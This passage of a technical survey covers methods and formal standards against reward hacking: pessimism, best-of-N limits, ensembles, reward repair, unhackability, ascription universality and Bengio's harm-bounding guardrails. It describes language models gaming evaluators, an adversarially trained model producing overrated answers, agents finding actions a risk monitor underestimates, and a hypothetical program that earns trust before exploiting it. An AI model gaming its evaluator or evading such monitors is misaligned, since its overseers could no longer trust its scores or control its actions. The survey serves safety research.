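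A distance penalty can separate good policies from hacks only if the hacks are far enough from the base policy relative to what they gain. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests this in small grid worlds, using a safe base policy, a policy trained on V (the good policy) and a policy trained on the flawed reward (the hack). The penalty weight must be low enough for the good policy to beat the base policy and high enough for it to beat the hack. If the good policy gains 2 points of U at a distance of 4, and the hack gains 5 points at a distance of 6, the weight must be both below 0.5 and above 1.5, which is impossible. In many of the cases the paper tested, no weight worked.

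Developers can instead penalise particular behaviours. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to read samples of a system's output during training and write penalties for bad habits that the evaluator seems to reward. A judge model then applies these penalties to every output. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the evaluator alone kept raising the evaluator's score but eventually lowered results on outside benchmarks. Adding the penalties allowed longer training with better results. This approach leaves the system free to move far from the base distribution, but it works only on flaws that the language model notices.

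## Pessimism and asking for more feedback

A distance penalty discourages unusual plans even when their quality is easy to judge. Pessimism instead discourages plans whose quality is uncertain. A pessimistic system replaces the score U with a low estimate of true utility,

L(a) = U(a) − λ · α(a),

and searches for the plan with the highest L. Here α(a) measures how uncertain the score of plan a is, and λ sets how much that uncertainty counts.

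Suppose a system can support a claim in two ways. Plan A is a familiar kind of persuasive essay on a question where human judges often disagree. Plan B is an unusual proof that a computer can mostly check.

| Plan | Base probability | Score U | Uncertainty α | L with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 0.01% | 6 | 1 | 5 |

A maximiser picks A, and a penalty for leaving the base distribution strengthens that preference. A pessimist with λ = 1 picks B. If the scores are right on average, picking B gives up two points in expectation for a better worst case. With λ below 0.5, the pessimist would pick A too.

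Suppose L never exceeds V, and let a* be the plan with the highest V. The plan with the highest L is then worth at least L(a*), so a pessimistic system loses at most V(a*) − L(a*), the amount by which L underestimates the best plan. A system that maximises the learned utility directly can lose as much as the largest overestimate of any plan it can find. A pessimistic system can therefore tolerate large errors on bad plans if α is large enough to cover them, but such an α is hard to find.

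### What a flawed evaluator allows

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how well any system can do if it can only sample from a base model and score the samples with a fixed, flawed evaluator. They describe the evaluator by its mean squared error on the base distribution,

ε² = E_B[(U − V)²].

They compare the system with some better policy P*, and call the system's shortfall in true utility its regret. The difficulty of matching P* depends on its coverage coefficient,

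C = Σ P*(a)²/B(a),

which is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of P* from the base distribution. A low C means that the base model already produces P*'s plans fairly often.

They prove that no method can guarantee a regret below

¼ · √(C · ε²).

For any method and any attainable C of at least 16, the method's regret is at least this large in some case with that coverage and that evaluator error.

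A small example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and the evaluator's error limit ε is 0.05. A certain group of plans makes up 1% of the base distribution, so a policy that samples only from this group has C = 100. The evaluator can misjudge every plan in the group by 0.5 and still meet its error limit, because 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.05². Suppose it gives every plan a score of 0.5. The group's true utility could then be 1 or 0, and drawing more samples wouldn't reveal which, because the scores are the same in both cases. A system that picks from the group with probability p loses 0.5(1 − p) if the group is good and 0.5p if it is bad, so for any p, at least one of these losses is 0.25 or more.

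Best-of-N falls short of this limit. Up to constant factors, Huang and colleagues bound its regret by

U_max · C · log(U_max/ε)/N + √N · ε,

where U_max is the highest possible score. Raising N makes the sample more likely to include a good plan, which shrinks the part of the bound that is divided by N. But because best-of-N can make a plan up to N times likelier, the mean squared error of its winners can reach N · ε². With ε = 0.05, the allowance for error is 0.1 at N = 4, 0.5 at N = 100 and 1 at N = 400, by which point it covers the whole range of utilities.

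Huang and colleagues show that this growth occurs in the worst case by constructing problems where the regret of best-of-N rises in proportion to √N · ε, apart from logarithmic factors. They also show that even the best N can leave a regret of about ε^(2/3). If developers made ε a thousand times smaller, that regret would shrink only a hundredfold, while the limit for an ideal method would shrink a thousandfold.

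### Pessimism while sampling

InferenceTimePessimism, the method that Huang and colleagues propose, reaches the limit up to a constant factor. It has a separate setting, β, for how cautious to be, so N only controls how much computation to spend. The method works as follows:

1. Draw N plans from the base model and score them.
2. Find the threshold t at which the average of max(0, U − t) over the sample equals β.
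3. Draw N more plans and go through them in order. Reject any that score below t, and accept the others with probability (U − t)/(U_max − t). Return the first plan accepted.
4. If no plan passes, return one further draw from the base model.

For example, take four equally common plans that score 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, with β = 0.15. The threshold is 0.5, because the top two scores exceed it by 0.2 and 0.4, an average of 0.15 over the four plans. The method accepts the plan scoring 0.7 with probability 0.4 and the plan scoring 0.9 with probability 0.8, so the top plan accounts for two-thirds of acceptances. With N = 4, the method accepts no plan about 24% of the time, so the top plan's overall share is about 57%, compared with 68% for best-of-4. As N grows, its share approaches two-thirds under this method and 100% under best-of-N.

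These steps approximate the policy that maximises the average score minus β/2 times the chi-squared divergence. The exact policy makes no plan more than U_max/β + 1 times as likely as before, however large N becomes. In the example, this limit is 7.7.

The method's penalty on distance from the base distribution B is also a form of pessimism. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which also gives the correlation bound, a policy P's average error is at most ε · √(1 + χ²(P‖B)). Subtracting that amount from the policy's average score gives a lower bound on its true utility. If designers know only the evaluator's average error on B, distance from B is their only measure of uncertainty.

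With β = ε/√C, the regret is at most a constant times √(C · ε²), and the method needs roughly U_max · √C/ε samples. Designers rarely know C or ε, so they have to tune β. Even ε is hard to measure if rare errors dominate it. In the running example, the flawed plan contributes 1.44 of the mean squared error of 2.44.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with up to 8,192 draws per problem. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model, with pessimism first and best-of-N second. The evaluators get larger from left to right, starting at 1.4 billion parameters.

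| Base model | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | +0.9 / −5.6 | +5.6 / +4.1 | +12.0 / +12.1 | +12.4 / +13.1 |
| Phi-3-Small | +0.3 / −3.1 | +1.3 / +1.2 | +5.4 / +5.7 | +4.8 / +5.9 |
| Mistral-7B | +4.2 / −12.1 | +25.4 / +22.5 | +57.3 / +58.3 | +53.2 / +63.7 |
| Llama-3-3B | +5.2 / −4.4 | +14.4 / +11.5 | +27.5 / +27.4 | +29.7 / +30.5 |

With the weakest evaluator, best-of-N made every model worse than a single draw, and pessimism avoided the loss. With the strongest, best-of-N did slightly better for three models and much better for Mistral-7B. The comparison also favours pessimism, because it uses the best β but an untuned N. Huang and colleagues report that best-of-N with a well-chosen N performs about as well as pessimism. Their theory predicts this for tasks where every answer is either right or wrong, because the policy that picks evenly among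 the correct answers doesn't favour any of them much more than the others. Pessimism's practical advantage is that it protects developers who don't know how bad their evaluator is.

### Lowering the scores of unfamiliar answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* criticises InferenceTimePessimism as too conservative because it penalises all unusual answers alike. The paper proposes estimating the uncertainty of each answer separately.

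The method, called caution, reverses a reinforcement learning technique called curiosity. In curiosity, a small network learns to predict some feature of each situation, and the agent earns a bonus wherever the prediction is poor, because a poor prediction suggests that the situation is new. Caution instead trains the network to predict the evaluator's internal activations at one layer, using ordinary answers from the base model as training data. When the system then scores an answer, it subtracts a multiple of the squared prediction error from the score. Training requires prompts but no human labels, and the penalty takes about as much computation as the score.

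In the main experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote up to 512 answers per question and OASST scored them. The predictor was trained only on answers to GSM8K training questions. The table gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Evaluator with caution | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
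| Caution alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

Caution prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two benchmarks, the best rule ignored OASST's scores and chose the most familiar-looking answer. The scores evidently made the choices worse there, and a correctly scaled penalty would have had to be large enough to cancel them. The results therefore show that familiarity was a good guide to correctness on these tasks, but they don't show that the penalised score was a reliable lower bound on true utility.

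Raising the weight of the caution penalty from 0.2 to 0.8 increased accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 from 72.5% to 81.0%. When the penalty was based on predicting the output of a random network, the usual choice in curiosity research, accuracy never exceeded 74.9%. An accompanying theorem shows that caution's advantage over best-of-N grows at least as fast as √(log N), but only for a simple linear model under strong conditions.

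Checking how closely an answer resembles the training data won't catch every error. If human judges consistently reward a confident tone, the training data will contain many confident wrong answers, and new ones will resemble them.

### Evaluators that share a mistake

Researchers had earlier tried to measure uncertainty with ensembles. They trained several evaluators on the same comparisons and averaged their scores. Sometimes they also subtracted the standard deviation of the scores, so that an answer the evaluators scored very differently got a lower estimate.

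Pessimism based on ensemble disagreement helps only with errors that differ between members. Suppose member i gives a plan the score V + c + e_i, where V is the plan's true utility, c is an error that all members share and e_i is the member's own error. As the ensemble grows, the e_i average out and the mean approaches V + c. The standard deviation doesn't depend on c, so it gives no indication of the shared error. For example, if five members score a plan between 7.9 and 8.1 and its true utility is 2, their scores differ by at most 0.2 but are all about 6 too high.

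*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found this pattern in language models. Ensembles did better than single evaluators, especially when their members had started from separate pretraining runs, but some kinds of reward hacking persisted because all the members made similar errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) later proved a general version. If a model trains on the average of n independently drawn evaluators, its expected true utility converges, at a rate of 1/√n, to the result of training on their shared average, so any bias in that shared average remains. In an experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), training against several evaluator models gave smoother progress than training against one, but accuracy on GSM8K eventually fell while the ensemble's score kept rising.

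Disagreement between evaluators can also be a poor signal of quality on ordinary answers. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained two evaluators that differed only in their random seeds and compared the gap between their scores with answer quality, as judged by a larger evaluator. The correlation was −0.05 on ordinary answers and −0.70 on answers from a model trained to make the two evaluators disagree. A large gap is therefore a useful warning, but penalising small gaps mostly adds noise.

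### Acting on the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies pessimism to an agent that is uncertain how the world works. The agent has a list of world-models, each a complete hypothesis about which observations and rewards follow from its actions. It gives each model a probability, which it updates by Bayes' rule. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

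At every step, the agent takes its most probable world-models until they cover more than a fixed share s of its belief. It rates each policy by the reward it expects from the policy in the worst of those models, and prefers the policy with the highest rating. A human mentor, or a policy already known to be safe, can act in its place. To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs. It defers if the mentor's expected reward in that world exceeds the agent's own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case reward is zero.

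Suppose the agent assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three world-models. A new shortcut would earn 0.9 in the first two and nothing in the last, while the usual route earns 0.6 in all three. The shortcut has the higher expected reward, at 0.81. With s = 0.8, the agent considers only the two most likely models and prefers the shortcut. With s = 0.95, it considers all three and prefers the usual route.

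Cohen and Hutter prove that such an agent tends not to do anything unprecedented. Let E be an event that has never happened. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

(1 − s)/w_E,

where w_E is the agent's initial probability for one particular false model. That model matches the real world until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever.

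The proof relies on this gloomy model making the same predictions as the true one until E happens, so no evidence before then can lower its probability relative to the true model's. The true model's probability can fall by bad luck, but the chance that it ever drops below 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k. So with high probability the gloomy model stays among those the agent considers. Any policy that causes E then has a worst case of zero, and the agent chooses something else or defers.

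Designers need only a list of world-models rich enough that detecting E takes no more computation than the models may use. They don't have to describe E or even think of it. If E is a catastrophe that the mentor would never cause, it will probably never happen.

This protection requires the agent to be very cautious. If w_E is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires s to be at least 0.99999999. The theorem also applies to welcome events, so an agent this cautious is equally unlikely to be the first to cure a disease. It can still outperform its mentor by choosing better among familiar actions. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor picks heads or tails at random even though heads gives twice the reward, and the agent learns to pick heads more often.

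In the long run, the agent's policy does at least as well as the mentor's, and the chance that it defers falls to zero. Cohen and Hutter give no bound on how long this takes, and the agent takes too much computation to run except with very simple lists of models.

### When caution leads to paralysis

A pessimistic agent that considers enough possibilities can find a way for any action to end in disaster. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 study by Gaskett in which planning for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good. Their agent avoids getting stuck by deferring to someone else when every option has a worst-case value of zero, so it depends on having someone to ask.

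*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that this dependence can be permanent. In its setting, each action has some chance of causing an irreparable catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise its chance of never causing one. In general, any algorithm either keeps asking the mentor at a constant rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour comes from a class that an ordinary learning algorithm could learn, both the rate of questions and the agent's shortfall can approach zero.

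*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the positive result to agents that also pursue rewards in environments where some mistakes are permanent. Their agent applies what it learns in one situation to similar ones, and its total shortfall and its number of questions both grow more slowly than time. An agent therefore needn't stay cautious forever, as long as it can get answers and generalise from them correctly.

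### Repairing the scores that a search exploits

The limit that Huang and colleagues proved applies to a fixed evaluator. New feedback can improve on that limit, and the search shows where feedback would be most useful. In the running example, a best-of-30,000 search has a 95% chance of returning the flawed plan. A person then has to check only one plan, instead of the 30,000 that random inspection would require.

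Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, turn this into an algorithm called Preference-Based Reward Repair. It starts from a utility function that someone has written by hand and a reference policy, which may be mediocre. Each round has three steps:

1. Train a policy to maximise the current utility function.
2. Ask people to compare its behaviour with that of the reference policy.
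3. Learn a correction from all the comparisons so far, add it to the original function, and start again.

A set of comparisons is usually compatible with many corrections. If people prefer run A to run B but the original function ranks B higher, the correction could raise A's score or lower B's. The algorithm is biased towards lowering B's, because reward hacking usually comes from overrated behaviour. It also discourages changes to the scores of pairs that the original function already ranked correctly. Both biases fade over the rounds, so other kinds of correction remain possible.

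Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this on the traffic, glucose, pandemic and tomato-watering tasks, using labels from a simulated judge whose noisy choices depended on V. Within the number of comparisons allowed, the repaired functions produced policies that beat the reference policy and matched or beat every alternative on all four tasks. The alternatives included learning a utility function from scratch and using Laidlaw and colleagues' distance penalties. Repair worked even with a randomly initialised reference policy.

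They also prove that once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that judges compare every possible pair of runs from the two policies, make no mistakes, and judge each run by how far its decisions fell short of the best available ones. It also assumes that the corrected function agrees with all their answers. The experiments didn't meet these conditions.

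A repair covers only the exploits the search has found so far. Longer training on the repaired functions eventually made the policy worse in the glucose task, but not in the traffic or pandemic tasks.

### Training the evaluator against its optimiser

Human comparisons are expensive, so some researchers try to make the evaluator more robust without collecting new ones. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, adjust an existing evaluator to minimise

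(score of its best-of-n answer − score of a reference answer) + w · (error in predicting human choices).

The evaluator lowers the scores of the answers it ranks highest, as far as the recorded comparisons allow. Best-of-n makes this practical because it immediately provides a strong adversary to the current evaluator without training a second model. The weight w limits this pessimism. If w is too small, the evaluator may also lower the scores of good answers, and the search will miss them.

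On a Reddit summarisation task, the adjustment raised the share of best-of-n summaries that beat human-written ones from 32.0% to 39.2%. Xu and colleagues then ran reinforcement learning with no KL penalty. The resulting model moved far from the training data and still generally matched or beat the established methods they compared it with. This supports the idea that distance is a poor substitute for uncertainty. But the accompanying guarantee covers only comparisons with policies whose answers are well represented in the data, and no adjustment can recover a fact about human preferences that the data doesn't contain.

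Bukharin and colleagues look for the evaluator's mistakes more aggressively. They use reinforcement learning to train a model to write answers that the evaluator scores highly but another evaluator scores poorly. This attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading evaluators, including one with 340 billion parameters. Some of the overrated answers had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle.

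They then added about 1,000 of these answers to the training data as the losing side of comparisons with ordinary answers, retrained the evaluator from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds the attack stopped working. Language models could then train against the new evaluator for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared. No person labelled the added comparisons, so the method relies on the other evaluator to identify bad answers, and it will miss any mistake the two evaluators share.

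### When the truth is not on the list

Pessimism protects only against the worst case a system considers. If every world-model on Cohen and Hutter's list treats a river as inexhaustible, then diverting it looks harmless in all of them, and raising s to 0.99999999 changes nothing. Their theorem assumes that the true world is on the list. Including every world-model a computer could simulate makes this assumption mild, but then no real computer could run the agent. Ensembles and learned evaluators cover far fewer possibilities.

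One response is to accept that every available model is wrong and choose the one whose errors do the least damage. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) applies this idea to simulators, the learned world-models in which a system practises. It treats training as a game in which an opponent looks for the policy whose simulated value differs most from its real value, and the simulator learns to reduce that gap. If a room contains a television showing static, a simulator trained for average accuracy may waste its limited capacity on the static, while one trained in this game can ignore it because it doesn't affect any policy's value. In continuous control tasks, the approach reduced prediction error in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

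Some gap remains if no simulator in the class is accurate, and the guarantees also weaken if the data rarely covers the situations an exploiting policy would reach. Dann and colleagues propose finding those situations by training an agent whose reward is the simulator's prediction error. They prove that no policy's real and simulated values can differ by more than a constant times the highest total reward such an agent could collect.

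That agent has to act in the real environment, because it can't discover the simulator's mistakes using the simulator alone. This is easy when the plans are essays or programs that people can inspect before using them, but dangerous when a single mistake can do permanent damage, since the agent would seek out the unfamiliar situations that a pessimistic agent avoids.

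## Formal standards for calling a search safe

Each method so far has its own measure of success. Some researchers have instead defined a safe search first and then asked what could meet the definition.

### Unhackable evaluators

An obvious standard is that a higher score should never come with a worse result. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this precise. An evaluator U is unhackable, relative to a set of policies, if for every pair of policies P and P′ in the set,

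E_P′[U] > E_P[U] implies E_P′[V] ≥ E_P[V].

A single pair that breaks the rule makes U hackable, even if the loss is tiny and no search would move from P to P′. Skalse and colleagues chose such a strict rule because nobody can reliably predict which policies a training run will pass through.

An evaluator that gives every policy the same score passes, but it is useless for search. An evaluator that ranks all policies exactly as V does also passes. Skalse and colleagues proved that, unless all policies are equally good, no other evaluator passes when the set contains every policy, including those that choose at random.

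| Plan | Score U | True utility V |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 2 |

This evaluator ranks the plans correctly but exaggerates how much better C is, so it can misrank policies that choose between plans at random. A policy that picks C 30% of the time and A otherwise has a higher average score than one that always picks B (3 instead of 1), but a lower true utility (0.6 instead of 1). B is worth a 10% chance of C by the evaluator's scores and a 50% chance by true utility, so any gamble between A and C with a chance of C between those two figures scores higher than B but has lower true utility. To rule out such errors, U has to agree with V about what every plan is worth as a gamble between the best plan and the worst, which makes the two functions identical up to scale and a constant.

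The theorem also covers policies that make many decisions in a row. Average U and average V are both linear in a policy's occupancy, the share of time it spends on each combination of situation and action. Unless U and V increase in exactly the same direction, some small change of policy raises one and lowers the other. Any set with room for small changes in every direction therefore contains a pair of policies that breaks the rule. Restricting the search to policies that score close to the maximum, or to policies that act almost deterministically, does not rule out such pairs, because both sets have this room.

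Restricting the system to a finite list of policies helps. In one of Skalse and colleagues' examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1, and must either clean each room or leave it. An evaluator that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. An evaluator that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which are worth more together. If the robot can act at random, the two-room evaluator also becomes hackable. Switching from always cleaning the kitchen to cleaning the attic half the time raises the evaluator's score U from 0 to 0.5 but lowers the true value V from 1 to 0.5.

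Skalse and colleagues proved that, for almost any finite list of policies, some imperfect but useful evaluator is unhackable. Their proof gradually turns V into its opposite. Two policies must tie before they can swap places in the ranking, so the function at the first tie treats some policies as equal that V ranks differently, but reverses none of V's rankings. It may tie very few policies. With two states and two actions, for example, there are four deterministic policies, and an unhackable evaluator can tie only one pair unless it ties all four. A language model also isn't limited to a finite list of policies, because it samples its answers and training shifts the probabilities gradually.

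Unhackability is also a poor guide to which searches are dangerous. The evaluator in the table fails the test, yet maximising it picks the best plan, and best-of-N, which uses only the ranking, never picks a worse plan over a better one. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict. It treats a good policy with a low score as seriously as a bad policy with a high score, although a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find a solution to climate change. They still recommend training with learned rewards only in a controlled setting and checking the resulting policy before deploying it, because a reward for a narrow task is hackable relative to everything else people care about.

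### Errors in the world-model

A system can have the right reward function and still choose badly because it mispredicts what its actions will do. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends the standard to this case. Let V(P) be the total reward policy P earns in reality, and U(P) the total that a learned world-model predicts. The world-model is exploitable if some pair of policies has

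U(P′) > U(P) and V(P′) < V(P).

The main theorem says that, on a set of policies with room for small changes in every direction, every world-model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies as reality does, or all the policies have equal value under the model or in reality. The theorem again covers near-optimal and near-deterministic policies.

A wrong prediction at one step affects every later step, so the total reward isn't linear in the world-model's probabilities, and Skalse and colleagues' proof doesn't carry over. The newer proof uses the fact that the total reward is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's action probabilities. If two such functions increase in the same direction throughout a small region, they do so everywhere, and then they rank all policies alike. Otherwise, some small change to the policy raises one and lowers the other. This argument also covers faulty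 rewards, so the older theorem is a special case.

The paper also shows that a finite list of policies doesn't always have an imperfect but unexploitable world-model. Its counterexample has three policies: one earns the full reward at every step, one never earns any reward, and one earns the full reward in only one of two situations. The counterexample is harmless because every possible world-model ranks these policies correctly, so no imperfect ranking exists.

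A relaxed standard is more useful. Call a world-model τ-exploitable if, for some pair of policies, it prefers the worse one by more than τ and reality prefers the better one by more than τ. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, each step counts γ times as much as the one before, and the world-model's predicted probabilities are off by at most δ in total variation, for every situation and action. Then the model is not τ-exploitable as long as the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

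H = ½ · [(1 + τ) + √((1 − τ)² + 4τ/δ)].

With τ set to 1, the maximum reward for one step, an error of δ = 0.01 allows a horizon of 11 steps. Making the model a hundred times as accurate (δ = 0.0001) extends the horizon only about ninefold, to 101 steps. No formula that uses only τ and δ can allow a longer horizon, because for any longer horizon the guarantee fails in some worlds.

The difficulty is that δ is the largest error anywhere, so a world-model that is completely wrong in one situation and perfect in all others has δ = 1 and a safe horizon of 1 + τ.

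### Distinguishing a loss from a catastrophe

A tolerance such as τ lets designers ignore small losses, but they still have to decide how large a loss is serious. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes two reference points. Baseline value is what people could expect if nobody deployed the system. Orthogonal value is what they could expect if the world followed a very simple course unrelated to their preferences, such as a random arrangement of its parts at every moment. Orthogonal value is usually far lower than baseline value, because people have spent a long time arranging the world to suit themselves.

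An outcome is more catastrophic the further it falls from the baseline value towards the orthogonal value. If these values are 100 and 0, a robot that breaks a vase might leave the world at 99.9, while one that leaves it at 10 has destroyed most of the baseline value. Marklund and colleagues do not use the worst possible outcome as a reference because only a malicious system would aim for it. They are concerned with harm as a by-product, like the harm people do to animals when they clear a rainforest.

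Both values are averages over the designers' uncertainty, including uncertainty about preferences they haven't written down but could, given enough time. So two teams with different beliefs could disagree about whether the same system is catastrophic.

### An evaluator that knows what the search knows

A search can exploit an evaluator only by finding something the evaluator has missed. Paul Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* uses this idea to define a standard called ascription universality, which roughly requires the evaluator to be at least as well informed as any computation it judges.

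Christiano compares the beliefs of a question-answering system A with those of a computation C. To find A's beliefs, people ask it questions. C may not answer questions at all, so people ascribe beliefs to it in any reasonable way, for example by assuming that a chess program is trying to win and working out what would make its moves sensible. Write E_A and E_C for the two sets of beliefs, as expected values, and E for the expectations of the person applying the standard. A dominates C, from that person's point of view, if for every bounded quantity Y and every simple property Φ of the two sets of beliefs,

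E[Y | Φ(E_A, E_C)] = E[E_A[Y] | Φ(E_A, E_C)].

The person expects A's estimate to be right on average, whatever they learn about how A and C compare. If A estimates a quantity at 5 and C estimates it at 9, the person expects it to be about 5. A family of systems is ascription universal if, for every computation C, the member assigned to C dominates every set of beliefs someone could reasonably ascribe to C. That member should need only slightly more computing power than C.

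This standard rules out the optimiser's curse when applied to a search. Let Y be a plan's true utility, let A's estimate of Y be the plan's score, and let Φ be the fact that this plan beat all the others. The formula then requires the winner's true utility to equal its score on average. The raw score fails this test in the first section's normal model, because a winner's true utility is on average only half its score. Halving every score fixes this from the viewpoint of someone who believes the normal model.

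But that person could be wrong. Someone who doesn't know about the flawed plan in the running example would approve the halved scores, even though those scores still rank that plan first. Christiano accepts that the standard depends on the judge's point of view. He argues that worries about AI safety start from some reason to expect harm, and that a system that meets the standard leaves the judge with no such reason. He also recognises that someone who examines many computations may find one that tricks A, so he recommends treating the whole process, including the selection, as the computation C.

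The standard is hardest to meet when a computation works for reasons nobody understands. Suppose a search through simple programs finds one that forecasts the stock market well. The program fills in a large table of numbers and reads its forecast from one cell. If the other cells encode accurate estimates of other facts, A has to know those facts too. A can easily learn that the forecasts are good, but it doesn't dominate the program unless it also works out what the rows and columns stand for. Without that understanding, a plan that depends on one of the hidden estimates could succeed or do harm in ways that A can't foresee.

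Christiano hopes that a careful Bayesian reasoner could find the right interpretation, because that interpretation would explain both the program's rules and its success, but he calls the argument speculative. A program with its own goals would be a harder case, because it could give true answers for years to earn trust and later exploit it.

The definition also has gaps. The equation fails unless A knows every fact the judge knows, even a number the judge has just thought up. A debate that Alice judges can't be universal from Bob's point of view unless Bob believes Alice knows everything he knows. Christiano also leaves open what counts as a reasonable way to ascribe beliefs. *Nuances with ascription universality* singles out this question for discussion. A commenter on the original post objects that the same behaviour is compatible with many different beliefs, so whoever interprets a computation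 partly decides what it believes.

Nobody has built a system that meets the standard. Christiano's candidates include debates between AI systems that a human judges, and amplification, which answers a hard question by combining many answers to easier ones. He thinks none of the practical versions would meet the standard without further ideas.

### Bounding the probability of harm

A less demanding standard requires only that the estimate of risk is never too low. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider a set of theories of the world, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. If an action's risk is acceptable even under the theory that rates it most dangerous, then its true risk is acceptable too.

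In one formal standard, a system has a countable list of theories and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. Each theory gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. The system ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each theory whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The risk estimate is the highest probability of harm given by any theory it keeps.

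Let w be the probability the system gave the true theory at the start. If α is less than η · w, then with probability at least 1 − η, the true risk never exceeds the estimate for any action. This is because, as in Cohen and Hutter's proof, the true theory's probability stays above η · w with probability at least 1 − η. In that case it also stays above α, so the system never drops the true theory.

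Suppose three theories have probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the risk of an action under them is 1%, 4% and 90% respectively. With α = 0.1, the system drops the last theory and estimates the risk at 4%, which is lower than the probability-weighted average of 6.2%. With α = 0.01, it keeps all three and estimates the risk at 90%. The guarantee therefore depends on choosing α well, and the right choice depends on w, which nobody knows.

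Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated slot machine with ten arms that explodes if it pays out too much, so high reward and safety conflict. The agent considered 1,024 equally likely reward vectors, so a 95% guarantee would require α below about 0.00005. In 10,000 runs, a guardrail with a very small α blocked almost every action, so the agent avoided most explosions but earned little. A large α allowed many explosions. Values in between did slightly better or slightly worse than averaging the risk over all theories.

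A limit on the risk of each action can also be misleading, because the total risk can still be high over a whole run. If an agent takes 25 actions that each have a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%.

The guarantee also depends on how the system learns about harm. One theory is that a label marks real harm, and another is that it marks harm someone has recorded. As long as the records are right, the evidence favours neither. If someone tampers with the records, the evidence will favour the wrong theory. With a small enough α, the system probably keeps both theories until the first failure. If the true theory counts tampering as harm, the system then has a chance to block the first attempt at tampering.

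Bengio and colleagues list several open problems. One is how to compute the probabilities at all. Another is that a trained neural network would in practice estimate the risk, and an agent proposing actions could learn to find the ones whose risk the network underestimates.

### From a risk estimate to an honest predictor

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that only estimates how likely statements are to be true. Its training data marks most text as something a person claimed, so the system can predict what people say without treating it as fact or acquiring their goals. Training never rewards it for what happens after someone uses its answers. Separate code, called scaffolding, turns predictions into actions and blocks any whose predicted risk is too high.

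The paper proves that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, assuming that such predictors are rare at the start of training and that training doesn't happen to favour them. To cause the kind of harm the paper covers, a predictor would have to underestimate risk in a coordinated way across many questions. If that took 40 particular errors, each with an independent 50% chance, a random predictor would have a chance of about one in a trillion of making them all.

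This guarantee differs from the 2024 one. It compares the predictor with the ideal Bayesian answer given its data, not with the truth, and it does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. A single rare mistake, like the flawed plan in the running example, needs no coordination, and an agent searching for actions that pass the risk check could still find it. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio set up to develop the approach, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* adds that an earlier version of the proposal holds only without scaffolding that gives the predictor goals, and that preventing such scaffolding is a matter of governance.

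The approach also aims for a weaker standard than ascription universality. Bengio's *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* accepts that the predictor might withhold something it knows, and argues that it is enough for the predictor not to lie. ELK (eliciting latent knowledge) is the problem of getting a model to report what it has learned internally.

### What people have to supply

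The table sets these standards beside the quantiliser's cost bound, the correlation bound and the regret bound from earlier sections.

| Standard | What it guarantees | Against which errors | What people must supply | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhackability | A higher U never means a lower V | Any error that doesn't reverse a ranking | A restricted set of policies, and enough knowledge of V to compare them | Random mixtures of policies |
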